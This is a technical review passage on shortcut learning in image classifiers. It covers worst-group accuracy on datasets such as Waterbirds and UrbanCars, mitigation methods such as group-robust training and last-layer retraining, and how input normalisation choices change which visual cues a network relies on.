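The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020. Its 4,795 training pictures fall into four groups.

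| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these pictures right, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. Alavi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, starting from ImageNet weights, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%.

A low score in one group may have a cause other than the shortcut. The Waterbirds training set has far fewer waterbirds than landbirds, so a network may do badly on waterbirds against any background. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water rules out this explanation. Scores for small groups are also uncertain. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so a score of 74% in that group has a margin of error of more than 3 points either way. If there are two shortcuts, the worst group is usually the one in which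 both mislead, so its score is not enough to tell which shortcut matters more.

### Holding out whole cameras and hospitals

Researchers can define groups only for shortcuts they already know about. Testing on images from a source not used in training can reveal others too.

Suppose two hospitals each provide 1,000 chest X-rays. Pneumonia appears in 90% of hospital A's images, because it mostly treats very sick patients, and in 10% of hospital B's. A classifier could identify each hospital by the metal token in its images and label all of A's images "pneumonia" and all of B's "healthy". If researchers mix the 2,000 images and set some aside at random for testing, this classifier would score about 90%. It would do no better than chance at a third hospital that has its own token and pneumonia in half of its images.

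All the images from one hospital, camera or patient should therefore go into either the training set or the test set, not both. Beery and colleagues did this with the new cameras in their camera-trap study. Holding out a hospital does not expose every shortcut, because it may use the same scanner as the training hospitals. One hospital is also only one example, however many images it provides, so it is better to hold out several in turn. If accuracy falls on the held-out images, researchers still need matched pairs to find the cause, since the patients will differ as well as the equipment.

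### Fixed and broken images

Accuracy and worst-group accuracy measure how often a classifier is wrong, but not which images it gets wrong. Suppose a team changes the software that prepares images for a classifier, and tests the classifier on the same 1,000 images before and after the change. The change corrects 60 errors and introduces 50 new ones.

| | New pipeline right | New pipeline wrong |
|---|---|---|
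| Old pipeline right | 750 | 50 |
| Old pipeline wrong | 60 | 140 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, which sounds like a small change, but 110 images changed between right and wrong.

Error consistency (κ), the measure from *Beyond accuracy* described earlier, summarises this in one number. The two pipelines are both right or both wrong on 890 images, an observed agreement of 0.89. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.80 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.686, so κ is (0.89 − 0.686) / (1 − 0.686), or about 0.65. The same rise in accuracy could have come from fixing 10 images and breaking none (κ = 0.97), or from fixing all 200 errors and creating 190 new ones (κ = −0.24).

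Klein and colleagues interpret a κ of 0.65 between two equally accurate classifiers as the value that would result if one copied the other's outcome, right or wrong, on 65% of images and was right or wrong independently on the rest. To estimate the uncertainty, they randomly draw a new set of the same size from the tested images, allowing repeats, and recalculate κ, repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval, which would be roughly 0.59 to 0.71 in the example.

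The improvement in accuracy is much less certain. If the new pipeline were no better than the old one, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 50 among the 110 changed images would still occur about 39% of the time. If the team also retrained the network, the new random starting weights alone would change some answers, so the fair comparison is with the changes between two networks trained on the same pipeline.

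κ has to be read together with the accuracies. If a pipeline raises accuracy from 80% to 95% by fixing 150 images and breaking none, κ is only 0.35, because the accuracies are so different. Klein and colleagues also show that if one classifier makes no errors, κ is zero whatever the other one does. The counts of fixed and broken images don't have this problem, so it makes sense to report them too.

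A high κ does not prove that two classifiers use the same cues. They may miss the same images because those images are blurred or have the wrong label. *Beyond accuracy* found that pairs of convolutional networks agreed about which images were difficult even more than pairs of people did. But the networks' agreement with people was close to chance on cue-conflict images and line drawings, so it is very unlikely that networks and people used the same strategy on those images.

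### Collecting balanced combinations

The simplest way to discourage a shortcut in training is to make it useless. If half the waterbirds and half the landbirds are shown against water, the background carries no information about which kind of bird is in the image.

Li and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars, a set of artificial pictures that each show a car against a background, with another object beside it. The network has to tell urban cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. It can use the background and the object as shortcuts. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on test pictures with the same proportions, but 69.2 points lower when both shortcuts were misleading.

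They balanced the set by discarding pictures until every combination was equally common. This reduced the drop from 69.2 points to 6.3, but accuracy at the original proportions fell to 71.1%. The rarest combination makes up 0.25% of each class, so keeping equal numbers of all four combinations leaves only 1% of the pictures. Collecting more pictures of the rare combinations would avoid that loss, but is impractical when there are many shortcuts. Alavi's other cat-and-dog experiment had 8,000 training pictures and four added shortcuts, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. The expected number of pictures in which all four shortcuts were misleading is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05.

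### Group-robust training

Group-robust training keeps all the pictures but pays more attention to the groups where the network does badly. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all pictures, so the 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect it. Sagawa and colleagues instead lowered the loss of the worst group:

minimise max_g L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Each group has a weight q_g. After each training step, the software multiplies q_g by exp(ηL_g), with a small constant η, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If one group has a loss of 2.0, another has 0.1, and η is 0.01, the first group's weight grows by about 1.9% relative to the other's at every step, and is 6.7 times larger after 100 steps if the losses stay the same.

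Sagawa and colleagues found that group-robust training alone was not enough for large networks. A large network can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, which reduces that group's training loss almost to zero without teaching the network to recognise other waterbirds on land. The method worked much better when combined with a strong penalty on large weights or with stopping training early. In Alavi's tests, group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 86.3%.

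### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have good features for the bird. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed training the network in the ordinary way, freezing everything before the last layer, and fitting a new last layer to a small set of pictures in which the groups are balanced. The new layer can give more weight to the features for the bird and less to those for the background. This takes little compute because only the last layer is retrained. In Alavi's tests, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 92.2%.

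Retraining the last layer works only if the network has already learned features of the object. Alavi retrained last layers on edited pictures in which the shortcuts no longer matched the label. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, using a network pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 98.2% when the whole network was retrained. On the cats and dogs with four shortcuts, using a network trained from scratch, it was 19.0% with the last layer retrained and 71.3% with the whole network retrained. Every shortcut in the cats and dogs dataset predicted the label better than the animal did, and the network had apparently learned too little about the animals for a new last layer to use.

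### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model computes its label only from scores for named concepts. One network scores a picture for concepts such as "webbed feet" and "flat bill", and a second classifier, usually a simple one, turns those scores into a label. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who named the design in 2020, tested it on pictures of birds whose backgrounds matched their species in training but not in the test. The concept bottleneck model made fewer errors than an ordinary network. A person can also correct a wrong concept score and see how the label changes.

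The classifier can still use shortcuts, because the scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. Researchers call this leakage. The table gives an invented example.

| Picture | "Webbed feet" | "Flat bill" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on water | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Duck on land | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| Hen on water | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.10 |
| Hen on land | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

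If a score above 0.5 means "yes", every concept prediction is correct. But the difference between the two scores reveals the background, and a linear classifier can give that difference enough weight to decide the label. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported in 2021 that the concept scores of real models also encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies did not remove all of it.

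Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the table, but shortcuts can also enter through the concept labels. Koh and colleagues gave every picture of a bird species the same concept labels, even when part of the bird was hidden. If a floating duck's feet are under water and its label still includes "webbed feet", the network can learn to give that concept a high score whenever it detects water. The concept labelled "webbed feet" is then partly a shortcut. A matched pair can reveal this, because the score for "webbed feet" should not change when only the background does.

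### Editing the training pictures

Researchers can also use replacement in training, giving each picture a random background while keeping its label. Alavi used this method to raise worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% on the version of Waterbirds with a watermark. The edits have to leave the bird unchanged. When 5% of them also swapped the bird for one of the other class without changing the label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%. The network learned from those pictures that the bird was a less reliable guide to the label, while the watermark still matched the label as often as before.

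The output a network is trained to produce also matters. Fu, Dong and Meng (2025), in *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, studied a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. With ordinary training, its performance kept improving on normal pictures, but on stylised versions it peaked midway through training and then declined. Training on stylised pictures did not help if the network also had to reproduce the new style, because it could succeed by copying it. They concluded that training should vary the style of the input while keeping the target output the same.

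### How the methods compare in 2026

Alavi compared several methods on Waterbirds, UrbanCars, CelebA (where gender is the shortcut for blond hair) and two versions of Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of dogs in different places. In the one-to-one version, each breed is linked to one kind of place, while in the many-to-many version, several breeds share several places. "Just Train Twice" trains a network briefly, then trains again with more weight on the pictures it got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

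| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| Group-robust training | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
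| Generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

Last-layer retraining beat group-robust training on four of the five datasets. Both need labels for the shortcut, which few real datasets have. Alavi's own method uses two kinds of edits, exact and generated, and does not need these labels. Exact edits are possible only where the pictures were assembled from separate parts, so their high scores show what perfect editing could achieve. Generated edits are closer to what someone could do with ordinary photographs, but their results were mixed, and on CelebA the checks rejected nearly all of them.

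This ranking is tentative. Alavi used the same optimiser for every method and always took the network from the end of training, which may have disadvantaged group-robust training because it often depends on early stopping. For last-layer retraining on UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found only 44.5% accuracy when both shortcuts were misleading, while Alavi found a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%. One possible reason is that they retrained the last layer on different pictures. Alavi's comparison did not include concept bottlenecks.

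### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

In most collections, researchers would know about some shortcuts but not others. Li and colleagues simulated this on UrbanCars by giving each method labels for only one of the two shortcuts. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both shortcuts were misleading. A plus sign means accuracy rose.

| Method | Shortcut labels used | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
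|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group-robust training | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group-robust training | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group-robust training | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Balancing by discarding | Background | +1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
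| Balancing by discarding | Object | 60.2 | +2.5 | 62.4 |

Whenever a method had labels for only one shortcut, the other shortcut reduced accuracy more than it did after ordinary training. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, a game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

Methods that guess the shortcut had the same problem. Just Train Twice assumes that the pictures a network gets wrong early in training are the exceptions to its shortcut. After one pass through UrbanCars, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the accompanying object 60.6% of the time, but after two passes the two figures were about equal. Using the errors from one pass reduced the effect of the background but increased that of the object. Using the errors from two passes did the opposite.

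Li and colleagues describe these results as greater reliance on the other shortcut, but Alavi's theory offers a different explanation. In a simple linear model, each cue adds a fixed amount to the right label's score if it points to that label, and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't. That amount is log(ρ / (1 − ρ)), where ρ is the cue's predictivity. Suppose the car's body has a predictivity of 90%, the background 95% and the accompanying object 80%, which gives amounts of 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table shows the totals when the body points to the right label. The network is right if the total is above zero.

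| Misleading cue | Network uses all three cues | Network ignores the object | Network ignores both shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | +0.64 | −0.75 | +2.20 |
| Accompanying object | +3.76 | +5.14 | +2.20 |
| Both | −2.13 | −0.75 | +2.20 |

When the background is misleading, the network that uses all three cues classifies the picture correctly only because the object helps to outweigh the background. Once the network stops using the object, it gets these pictures wrong, even though it gives the background no more weight than before. A growing gap therefore doesn't prove that the network relies more on the remaining shortcut.

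The theory also predicts that removing a shortcut never makes the worst group worse. The UrbanCars results are consistent with this, since the drop when both shortcuts mislead was smaller than 69.2 points in every row. Alavi found the same pattern in Waterbirds with a watermark added. When the network learned to ignore the watermark, accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%, but worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%. When it learned to ignore both shortcuts, worst-group accuracy was 98.2%. *MiMu* (2025) reports the reverse trade-off. Networks trained on ImageNet-9 pictures with a background shortcut did better when the training pictures also had a watermark shortcut, apparently because they relied less on the background.

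The evidence from ordinary ImageNet training is weaker. When Li and colleagues used stylised pictures to reduce reliance on texture, the effect of a watermark on recognising cartons grew from 30 to 36 percentage points. The validation set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so this six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture and combining the layers' outputs according to the kind of alteration the network detected. On UrbanCars, this left drops of 2.1 points for a misleading background, 2.7 for a misleading object and 5.9 for both. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for individual pictures, but its users have to know which kinds of shortcut to alter. One cue may also be easier to correct for than the other. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) removed the two cues from UrbanCars pictures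 one at a time and reports that its own method corrected the use of backgrounds more completely than the use of accompanying objects.

*Invisible Shortcuts* reports that a layer trained to remove traces of JPEG settings also weakened traces of resizing and camera type. The researchers say this contradicts the trade-off reported by Li and colleagues. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on how much the shortcuts have in common. JPEG compression, resizing and cameras all leave fine pixel patterns, so a network may detect them with some of the same features, and removing those features would weaken all three traces. A forest road and a cow look nothing alike, so learning to ignore one need not affect how the network uses the other.

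One of Alavi's experiments fits this explanation. Training a network to ignore four of eight distinct shortcuts added to pictures of cats and dogs did not help with the other four. Accuracy on pictures where only some of those four were misleading fell by 42.4 points on average. But the two groups also measured different things. Li and colleagues measured accuracy when a shortcut was misleading, while *Invisible Shortcuts* measured how well probes could identify a trace and how much the trace disturbed comparisons between pictures. A direct test would use the same measure for both kinds of shortcut and check how much the network relies on the same features to detect them.

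## What each kind of input normalisation keeps and removes

Some kinds of input normalisation can remove a shortcut before the network receives the picture. They turn pictures that differ only in that shortcut, such as the brightness of the lighting, into the same numbers, so no later layer can use it. Other kinds preserve every cue but change their relative strengths, which can affect what the network learns.

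### The same constants for every picture

Most image classifiers use dataset-constant standardisation. The software divides each pixel value by 255, subtracts a mean μ and divides by a spread σ, with one pair of constants for each colour channel:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

Iglovikov, in *Input Normalization*, lists the constants for several common families of networks.

| Networks | Means (red, green, blue) | Spreads (red, green, blue) |
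|---|---|---|
| Most networks trained on ImageNet | 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 | 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 |
| CLIP | 0.481, 0.458, 0.408 | 0.269, 0.261, 0.276 |
| Inception, many vision transformers | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| YOLO, which locates objects | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The network's first layer can absorb this rule. Suppose a feature multiplies a standardised red value by a weight w and adds a bias b. Then

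w(x − μ)/σ + b = (w/σ)x + (b − wμ/σ)

A feature with weight w/σ and bias b − wμ/σ therefore gives the same output from the original value. If w is 2, b is 0.1 and the red value is 0.6, standardising with the ImageNet constants gives an output of 1.10. A weight of 8.73 and a bias of −4.14 give the same output from the original 0.6. Mao's *Neural Network Batch Normalization Fusion* works through the same algebra for whole convolutional layers, where engineers use it to merge two computing steps into one.

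The match can fail at the borders. Many convolutional layers pad the picture with a border of zeros so that the filters can reach the edge. Zero represents the average colour in a standardised picture, but black in the original. Padding the original with μ instead of zero restores the match. *Diverse Branch Block* (2021) uses a similar fix when merging two convolutions.

Apart from this detail, every classifier of standardised images has an exact equivalent that works on the original ones. Standardising with dataset constants therefore removes no cues, and a network that relied on a pond or a camera trace could still use them after standardisation.

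### How constants affect learning

Training may still reach different weights, because the size of a first-layer update depends on the input values. Subtracting the mean can make a large difference. A 3-by-3 filter on a colour picture has 27 inputs. If these vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, a linear model learns their total, the overall brightness, fastest. This pattern has an eigenvalue of 6.83, compared with 0.083 for any contrast between the inputs, so contrasts take 82 times as long to learn. After the mean is subtracted, all the patterns have an eigenvalue of 0.083. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are similar, so the model still learns overall brightness faster, but by a smaller margin. Iglovikov notes that the proof behind this kind of argument covers only a single linear layer with squared loss.

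Dividing each colour channel by its own spread can change the balance between colours. ImageNet's three spreads are within about 2% of each other, so the balance hardly changes. But if another collection's red values had a spread of 0.20 and its blue values 0.05, the division would make blue four times as strong relative to red as it was before. Since a linear model's learning speed depends on the square of a cue's amplitude, the model would then learn a blue cue 16 times as fast relative to a red one. If the blue channel mostly contains a tint from one scanner, this makes the tint more available as a shortcut.

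Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, also depends on the scale of the inputs. In the example above, the feature needs a weight of 8.73 on original values but 2 on standardised ones, so the penalty on that weight is 19 times as large without standardisation.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, analysed this effect for linear regression. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is present in a share q of n examples, and the software divides it by s before fitting. With a penalty λ on squared weights, and with uncorrelated features and no noise, the estimated effect is

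true effect × nv / (nv + λs²), where v = q(1 − q)

With 1,000 examples and a penalty of 100, a model trained without scaling (s = 1) recovers 71% of the effect of a feature present in half the examples, but only 32% if the feature is present in 5% of them. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation raises both figures to 91%. Standardisation can therefore strengthen a rare cue, whether conceptual or a shortcut. Larsson and Wallin also tested a penalty that can drop features by setting their weights to zero. On one real dataset, the five features with the largest weights under one scaling rule all had weights of zero under another.

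Iglovikov takes the success of such different constants as a sign that their exact values matter little. That is plausible for accuracy, but the values may still affect which images a network gets wrong.

### Each picture by its own mean and spread

Per-image standardisation uses the same formula but calculates μ and σ from each image separately. A dark row of pixels with values 10, 20, 30 and 40 has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 11.2. A brighter row with values 110, 130, 150 and 170 has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 22.4. Both rows become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the network receives the same input for both.

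The brighter row is the darker one multiplied by 2, plus 90. Wei and Wu (2026), in *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models*, prove that standardisation removes only this kind of difference. Two inputs x and y give the same result exactly when y = ax + b for some positive a and any b. If both become z, then x = s₁z + m₁ and y = s₂z + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are their means and s₁ and s₂ their spreads. Eliminating z gives y = (s₂/s₁)x plus a constant. Per-image standardisation therefore removes a picture's overall brightness and contrast, but keeps shapes, textures and a shadow that covers only half the picture.

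Brightness is evidence when the task is to tell day from night, but a shortcut when it comes from the camera's exposure and happens to match the label. Iglovikov notes that day and night images can look the same after per-image standardisation. In medical scans, the meaning of brightness also depends on its source. According to Schwarzhans, George and colleagues (2024), in *Intensity Normalization Techniques and Their Effect on the Robustness and Predictive Power*, CT values have an absolute meaning, while MRI values vary with the machine and its settings.

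Standardising each picture separately can also amplify noise in nearly blank pictures. TensorFlow's *tf.image.per_image_standardization* never divides by less than 1/√N, where N is the number of values in the picture, to prevent division by zero when a picture is completely uniform. For a 224-by-224 colour picture with values from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.0026, or about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255. A picture of fog with a spread of one level is above the limit, so the function stretches it to the same contrast as any other picture. Sensor noise and compression marks that were too faint to see may then be the strongest patterns in it.

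### When the background changes the object's values

Per-image standardisation can also make an object's values depend on what surrounds it. The table shows two object pixels with values of 100 and 120 beside two dark or two bright background pixels. The dataset constants in this example are a mean of 120 and a spread of 60.

| Background pixels | Object, dataset constants | Object, per-image standardisation |
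|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | −0.33, 0.00 | 0.77, 1.21 |
| 220, 220 | −0.33, 0.00 | −1.17, −0.81 |

The bright background raises the mean from 65 to 165, so the same object goes from brighter than average to darker than average. Its internal contrast also falls, from 0.44 to 0.36. A network that used only the object's pixels could therefore change its answer when the background changed. In a matched-pair test, this would look as if the network had learned to use the background. Repeating the test with the object's standardised values held fixed would show whether the normaliser was responsible.

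Random crops have a similar effect in training. If two crops show the same dog with different amounts of sky, the dog's pixels get different values in each. Iglovikov shows that this is equivalent to randomly changing the dog's brightness and contrast, which may teach the network to rely less on both. He suggests this may be why some successful competitors in machine-learning contests prefer per-image standardisation, though his evidence for the preference is one competitor's account.

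Software can leave out the background of a medical scan when calculating the mean and spread used to normalise it. Schwarzhans and colleagues compared three ways to standardise breast MRI scans, using values from the whole image, the breast tissue or the tumour alone. The whole-image version includes irrelevant background, and the tumour version sets every tumour's average brightness to zero, which removes any evidence it held. *Comparison of intensity normalization methods in prostate, brain, and breast cancer* also used statistics from within a mask of each patient's tissue.

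*Harmonization Strategies in Multicenter MRI-Based Radiomics* lists seven proposed principles for normalising scans, one of which is that disease should not affect the normalised values. Normalising over a mask that includes both healthy and diseased tissue can violate this principle. A large, bright tumour raises the mean within the mask, so healthy tissue in that patient gets lower values than the same tissue in someone without such a tumour.

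Background can also distort dataset constants. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025) warns that microscope images often contain so much empty background that normalisation emphasises its noise. *Weakly Supervised Set-Consistency Learning Improves Morphological Profiling of Single-Cell Images* (2024) tested a compromise between the two kinds of standardisation, which takes the mean and spread from control cells in the same experimental batch. If the control cells have a mean of 50 and a spread of 10, a cell with an average of 80 gets a standardised average of 3, whereas using its own statistics would give 0. This keeps the difference between the cell and the controls but removes brightness differences that affect the whole batch.

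### Ranks, edges and correlations

Histogram equalisation replaces each pixel's value with its rank in the picture, calculated as 255 times the share of pixels that are no brighter than it. The rows 10, 20, 30, 40 and 10, 11, 12, 200 both become 64, 128, 191, 255. This removes any change in brightness that preserves the order of the pixels, including the brightness curves that cameras apply, which per-image standardisation does not remove. It also discards the sizes of the differences between pixel values, so the steps of 1 and 188 in the second row both become steps of about 64. Faint variation in large smooth areas, such as grain in a sky, becomes stronger relative to large contrasts.

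Clipping, a cruder way to deal with extreme values, sets the darkest 1% and brightest 1% of pixels to fixed limits before stretching the rest. Schwarzhans and colleagues rejected it for breast MRI because the tumours were among the brightest 1% of pixels, so clipping would have erased the differences in brightness inside them.

Local contrast normalisation compares each pixel with its neighbours. The simplest version subtracts a blurred copy of the picture, and some versions also divide by the local spread. If the blur averages three pixels, the row 50, 50, 50, 100, 100, 100 becomes 0, 0, −17, 17, 0, 0. Adding 80 to every pixel in the original row gives the same result. The method removes overall brightness and most gradual shading, so edges and fine texture become relatively stronger. With this blur, stripes that repeat every 2 pixels become 1.33 times as strong, while stripes that repeat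 every 32 pixels shrink to 0.013 of their strength. The fine stripes become about 100 times stronger relative to the coarse ones, and faint compression traces could gain in the same way.

In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) subtracted from each street photograph the average of five increasingly blurred copies of it. They trained networks on the results to label every pixel by category, mostly to test whether daytime training would carry over to night. These networks did about as well as ordinary ones on pictures like those in training, and better on night pictures. Absolute brightness was apparently unnecessary for this task, though it could matter more when a classifier gives one label to a whole picture.

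Whitening not only rescales the data, as dividing each channel by its spread does, but also removes correlations between pixels. If two neighbouring pixels usually rise and fall together, their sum might have a spread of 5 and their difference a spread of 1. Whitening rescales both spreads to 1, so the difference grows fivefold relative to the sum. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so fine details generally gain the most.

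If there are enough pictures to estimate all the correlations, whitening is reversible and removes no cue from an individual picture. It can still do a lot of damage to learning. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the directions with the most variation contain the useful signal and those with little variation contain mostly noise, whitening makes a linear model fit both at the same speed instead of learning the signal first.

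Wadia and colleagues also proved that a network whose first layer connects to every pixel can use the training pictures only through their similarities to each other and to the test picture. When there are no more pictures than values per picture (3,072 for CIFAR-10), whitening reduces the similarity between any two training pictures to zero, so a duck is no more similar to another duck than to a boat. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a 20% performance gap remained for fully connected networks even with about ten times as many pictures as values. Convolutional networks also did worse with whitening. However, whitening sped up training, and the researchers suggest that milder forms may avoid most of the harm.

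### Colour and size

Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values with one weighted sum. Stracke and colleagues give a common formula:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Greyscale conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a weighted average. With the standard weights (0.299, 0.587 and 0.114), a red berry with values (200, 50, 50) and a green leaf with values (50, 126, 50) both become 95, so the berry's outline against the leaf disappears. With equal weights, the berry would be 100 and the leaf 75, so the choice of weights decides which colours become indistinguishable. Shape and texture become relatively stronger cues where they also involve differences in brightness.

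Stracke and colleagues also recombined the colours in pictures into three channels, for black–white, red–green and blue–yellow contrast. This removes no cue, because the first layer can reverse the conversion, but it changes the relative scale of the colours.

White balancing is meant to remove the colour of the light. A simple method called grey-world scales the three colour channels so that they have the same average. If the averages are 150 for red, 100 for green and 75 for blue, the multipliers are 0.67, 1 and 1.33. A white shirt that appeared orange under a warm lamp, at (240, 160, 120), becomes a neutral (160, 160, 160). But if a photograph taken in neutral daylight has the same averages because it is full of sand, the method turns the sand grey. It removes the average colour whether it came from the light or the scene, and colour differences within the picture then matter relatively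 more.

Standardising each channel by its own statistics in the image also removes a colour cast. Unlike white balancing, it also gives the channels equal contrast, and Iglovikov warns that this loses relationships between them. Stain normalisation, used on microscope slides, corrects for variation in dyes rather than in the light source.

Shrinking an image removes fine texture more than coarse shape and background. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels, for example, reduces a picture 896 pixels wide to 224. Stripes one pixel wide become uniform grey, while a lake that fills half the picture still fills half of it. A bird 28 pixels wide shrinks to 7 pixels, so it may lose the markings that identify its species while its background remains clear. Stretching a rectangular photograph into a square also changes the proportions of objects, which can matter if the network has to tell a circular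 plate from an oval one.

If the software keeps every second pixel instead of averaging, it can create patterns that were not in the original image. In the row 0, 0, 255, 0, 0, 255, 0, 0, 255, 0, 0, 255, every third pixel is white. Keeping every second pixel leaves 0, 255, 0, 0, 255, 0, whose white pixels were six pixels apart in the original. This can turn a fine weave into broad stripes.

### Three routes to different errors

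A classifier with normalisation rule R and network g outputs g(R(x)) for a picture x. Changing R can change which pictures the classifier gets wrong by removing a cue, changing the balance of cues in training, or creating a mismatch between training and use.

When R gives two different pictures the same values, it removes the difference between them, so g must give them the same label. Per-image standardisation, for example, removes differences in overall brightness. If a classifier has learned to associate bright pictures with polar bears, this could correct its errors on overexposed brown bears. But it would also remove the main evidence for telling close-ups of white plaster from close-ups of grey plaster.

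R can rebalance cues even when it keeps all of them, but only by changing the ratio of their amplitudes. In the earlier example, a linear model at first learns a less predictive shortcut three times as fast as the core cue. Halving only the shortcut's amplitude would cut its initial rate from 2.4 to 0.6, below the core cue's 0.8. Hermann and colleagues varied only the amplitude ratio in their experiments because, as they explain, only relative amplitude matters.

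A mismatch arises when the software normalises inputs differently in training and in use. Suppose a network trained with ImageNet constants receives unstandardised pictures with values from 0 to 1. A value v then has the same effect as an original value of μ + σv had in training. For red, the range from black to full brightness shrinks to 0.485–0.714, or 124–182 out of 255. The network in effect receives a pale picture with less than a quarter of the normal contrast. Milder mismatches are harder to notice, such as using ImageNet constants with a CLIP model, which raises the contrast of the red channel by about 17%.

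To find out why two normalisation rules lead to different errors, a team can train one network with each rule and test both networks with both rules. If a network makes extra errors only when the test rule differs from its training rule, the mismatch caused them. If the errors still differ when each network is tested with its own training rule, the cause is removal of information, rebalancing or random differences between training runs. A reversible rule doesn't remove information. For per-image standardisation, the team can also train a new network that receives the discarded mean and standard deviation as two extra inputs. If this network makes the same errors as the one trained without standardisation, removal probably explains the change.

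### Testing the normaliser alone

A classifier that gives the same answers for bright and dark versions of a picture may have learned to ignore brightness, or its normaliser may have removed the difference. If the normaliser removed it, even an untrained network would give the same answers for both versions. Writing T for the change in brightness and R for the normaliser, if R(T(x)) = R(x), then g(R(T(x))) = g(R(x)) for every network g.

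Wei and Wu propose comparing a trained encoder, the part of the network that computes features, with its normaliser alone. They tested this on Raman spectra, which chemists use to identify substances by how they scatter laser light. Laboratories clean up these spectra in different ways, so a useful model should work whichever method was used.

Wei and Wu's model learned from 815,000 spectra. It first subtracts each spectrum's median and divides the result by a measure of the spectrum's spread. Wei and Wu trained simple classifiers on either the model's features or the normalised spectra alone. They used six datasets and six ways of preparing the spectra, and tested each classifier on spectra prepared in the same way or a different way.

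| Input to the simple classifier | Same preparation | Different preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised spectra alone | 94.0% | 52.0% |
| Features from the trained encoder | 90.9% | 50.5% |

The encoder did not improve accuracy on differently prepared spectra (difference −1.5 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −4.6 to +3.3). In the original comparison, against a baseline of spectra without normalisation, the model had appeared to keep 18 points more of its accuracy. That advantage disappeared when Wei and Wu excluded the pairs of preparations that the normaliser made identical.

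The encoder had still learned something, since the trained encoder beat an untrained one by 5.4 points where the normaliser left a difference between preparations. In a model for heart recordings, the encoder was 10.8 points more accurate than its normaliser after a change of preparation, but it kept a smaller share of its original accuracy than the normaliser did. Whether the encoder seems to help can therefore depend on whether a researcher reports accuracy after the change or the share of accuracy kept.

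In a further experiment, Wei and Wu trained small networks on spectra with random changes of scale and offset, applied either before or after normalisation. They then measured how far the features moved when they applied such changes after normalisation. Training with changes after normalisation reduced this distance from 0.334 to 0.041, but it stayed at about 0.33 when the changes came before, because the normaliser removed them before the network could learn from them. By the same reasoning, random changes to a whole photograph's brightness teach a network almost nothing if per-image standardisation follows.

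The control also works for photographs, but the researcher has to check what the normaliser removes. Wei and Wu count a change as removed if, in at least 99% of the inputs, every normalised value changes by less than 0.001. Doubling the brightness of the row 110, 130, 150, 170 should give 220, 260, 300, 340, and per-image standardisation would then give both rows the same values. But an ordinary image file can't store values above 255, so the doubled row becomes 220, 255, 255, 255 and standardises to −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58. The normaliser cannot restore the lost differences between the three brightest pixels.

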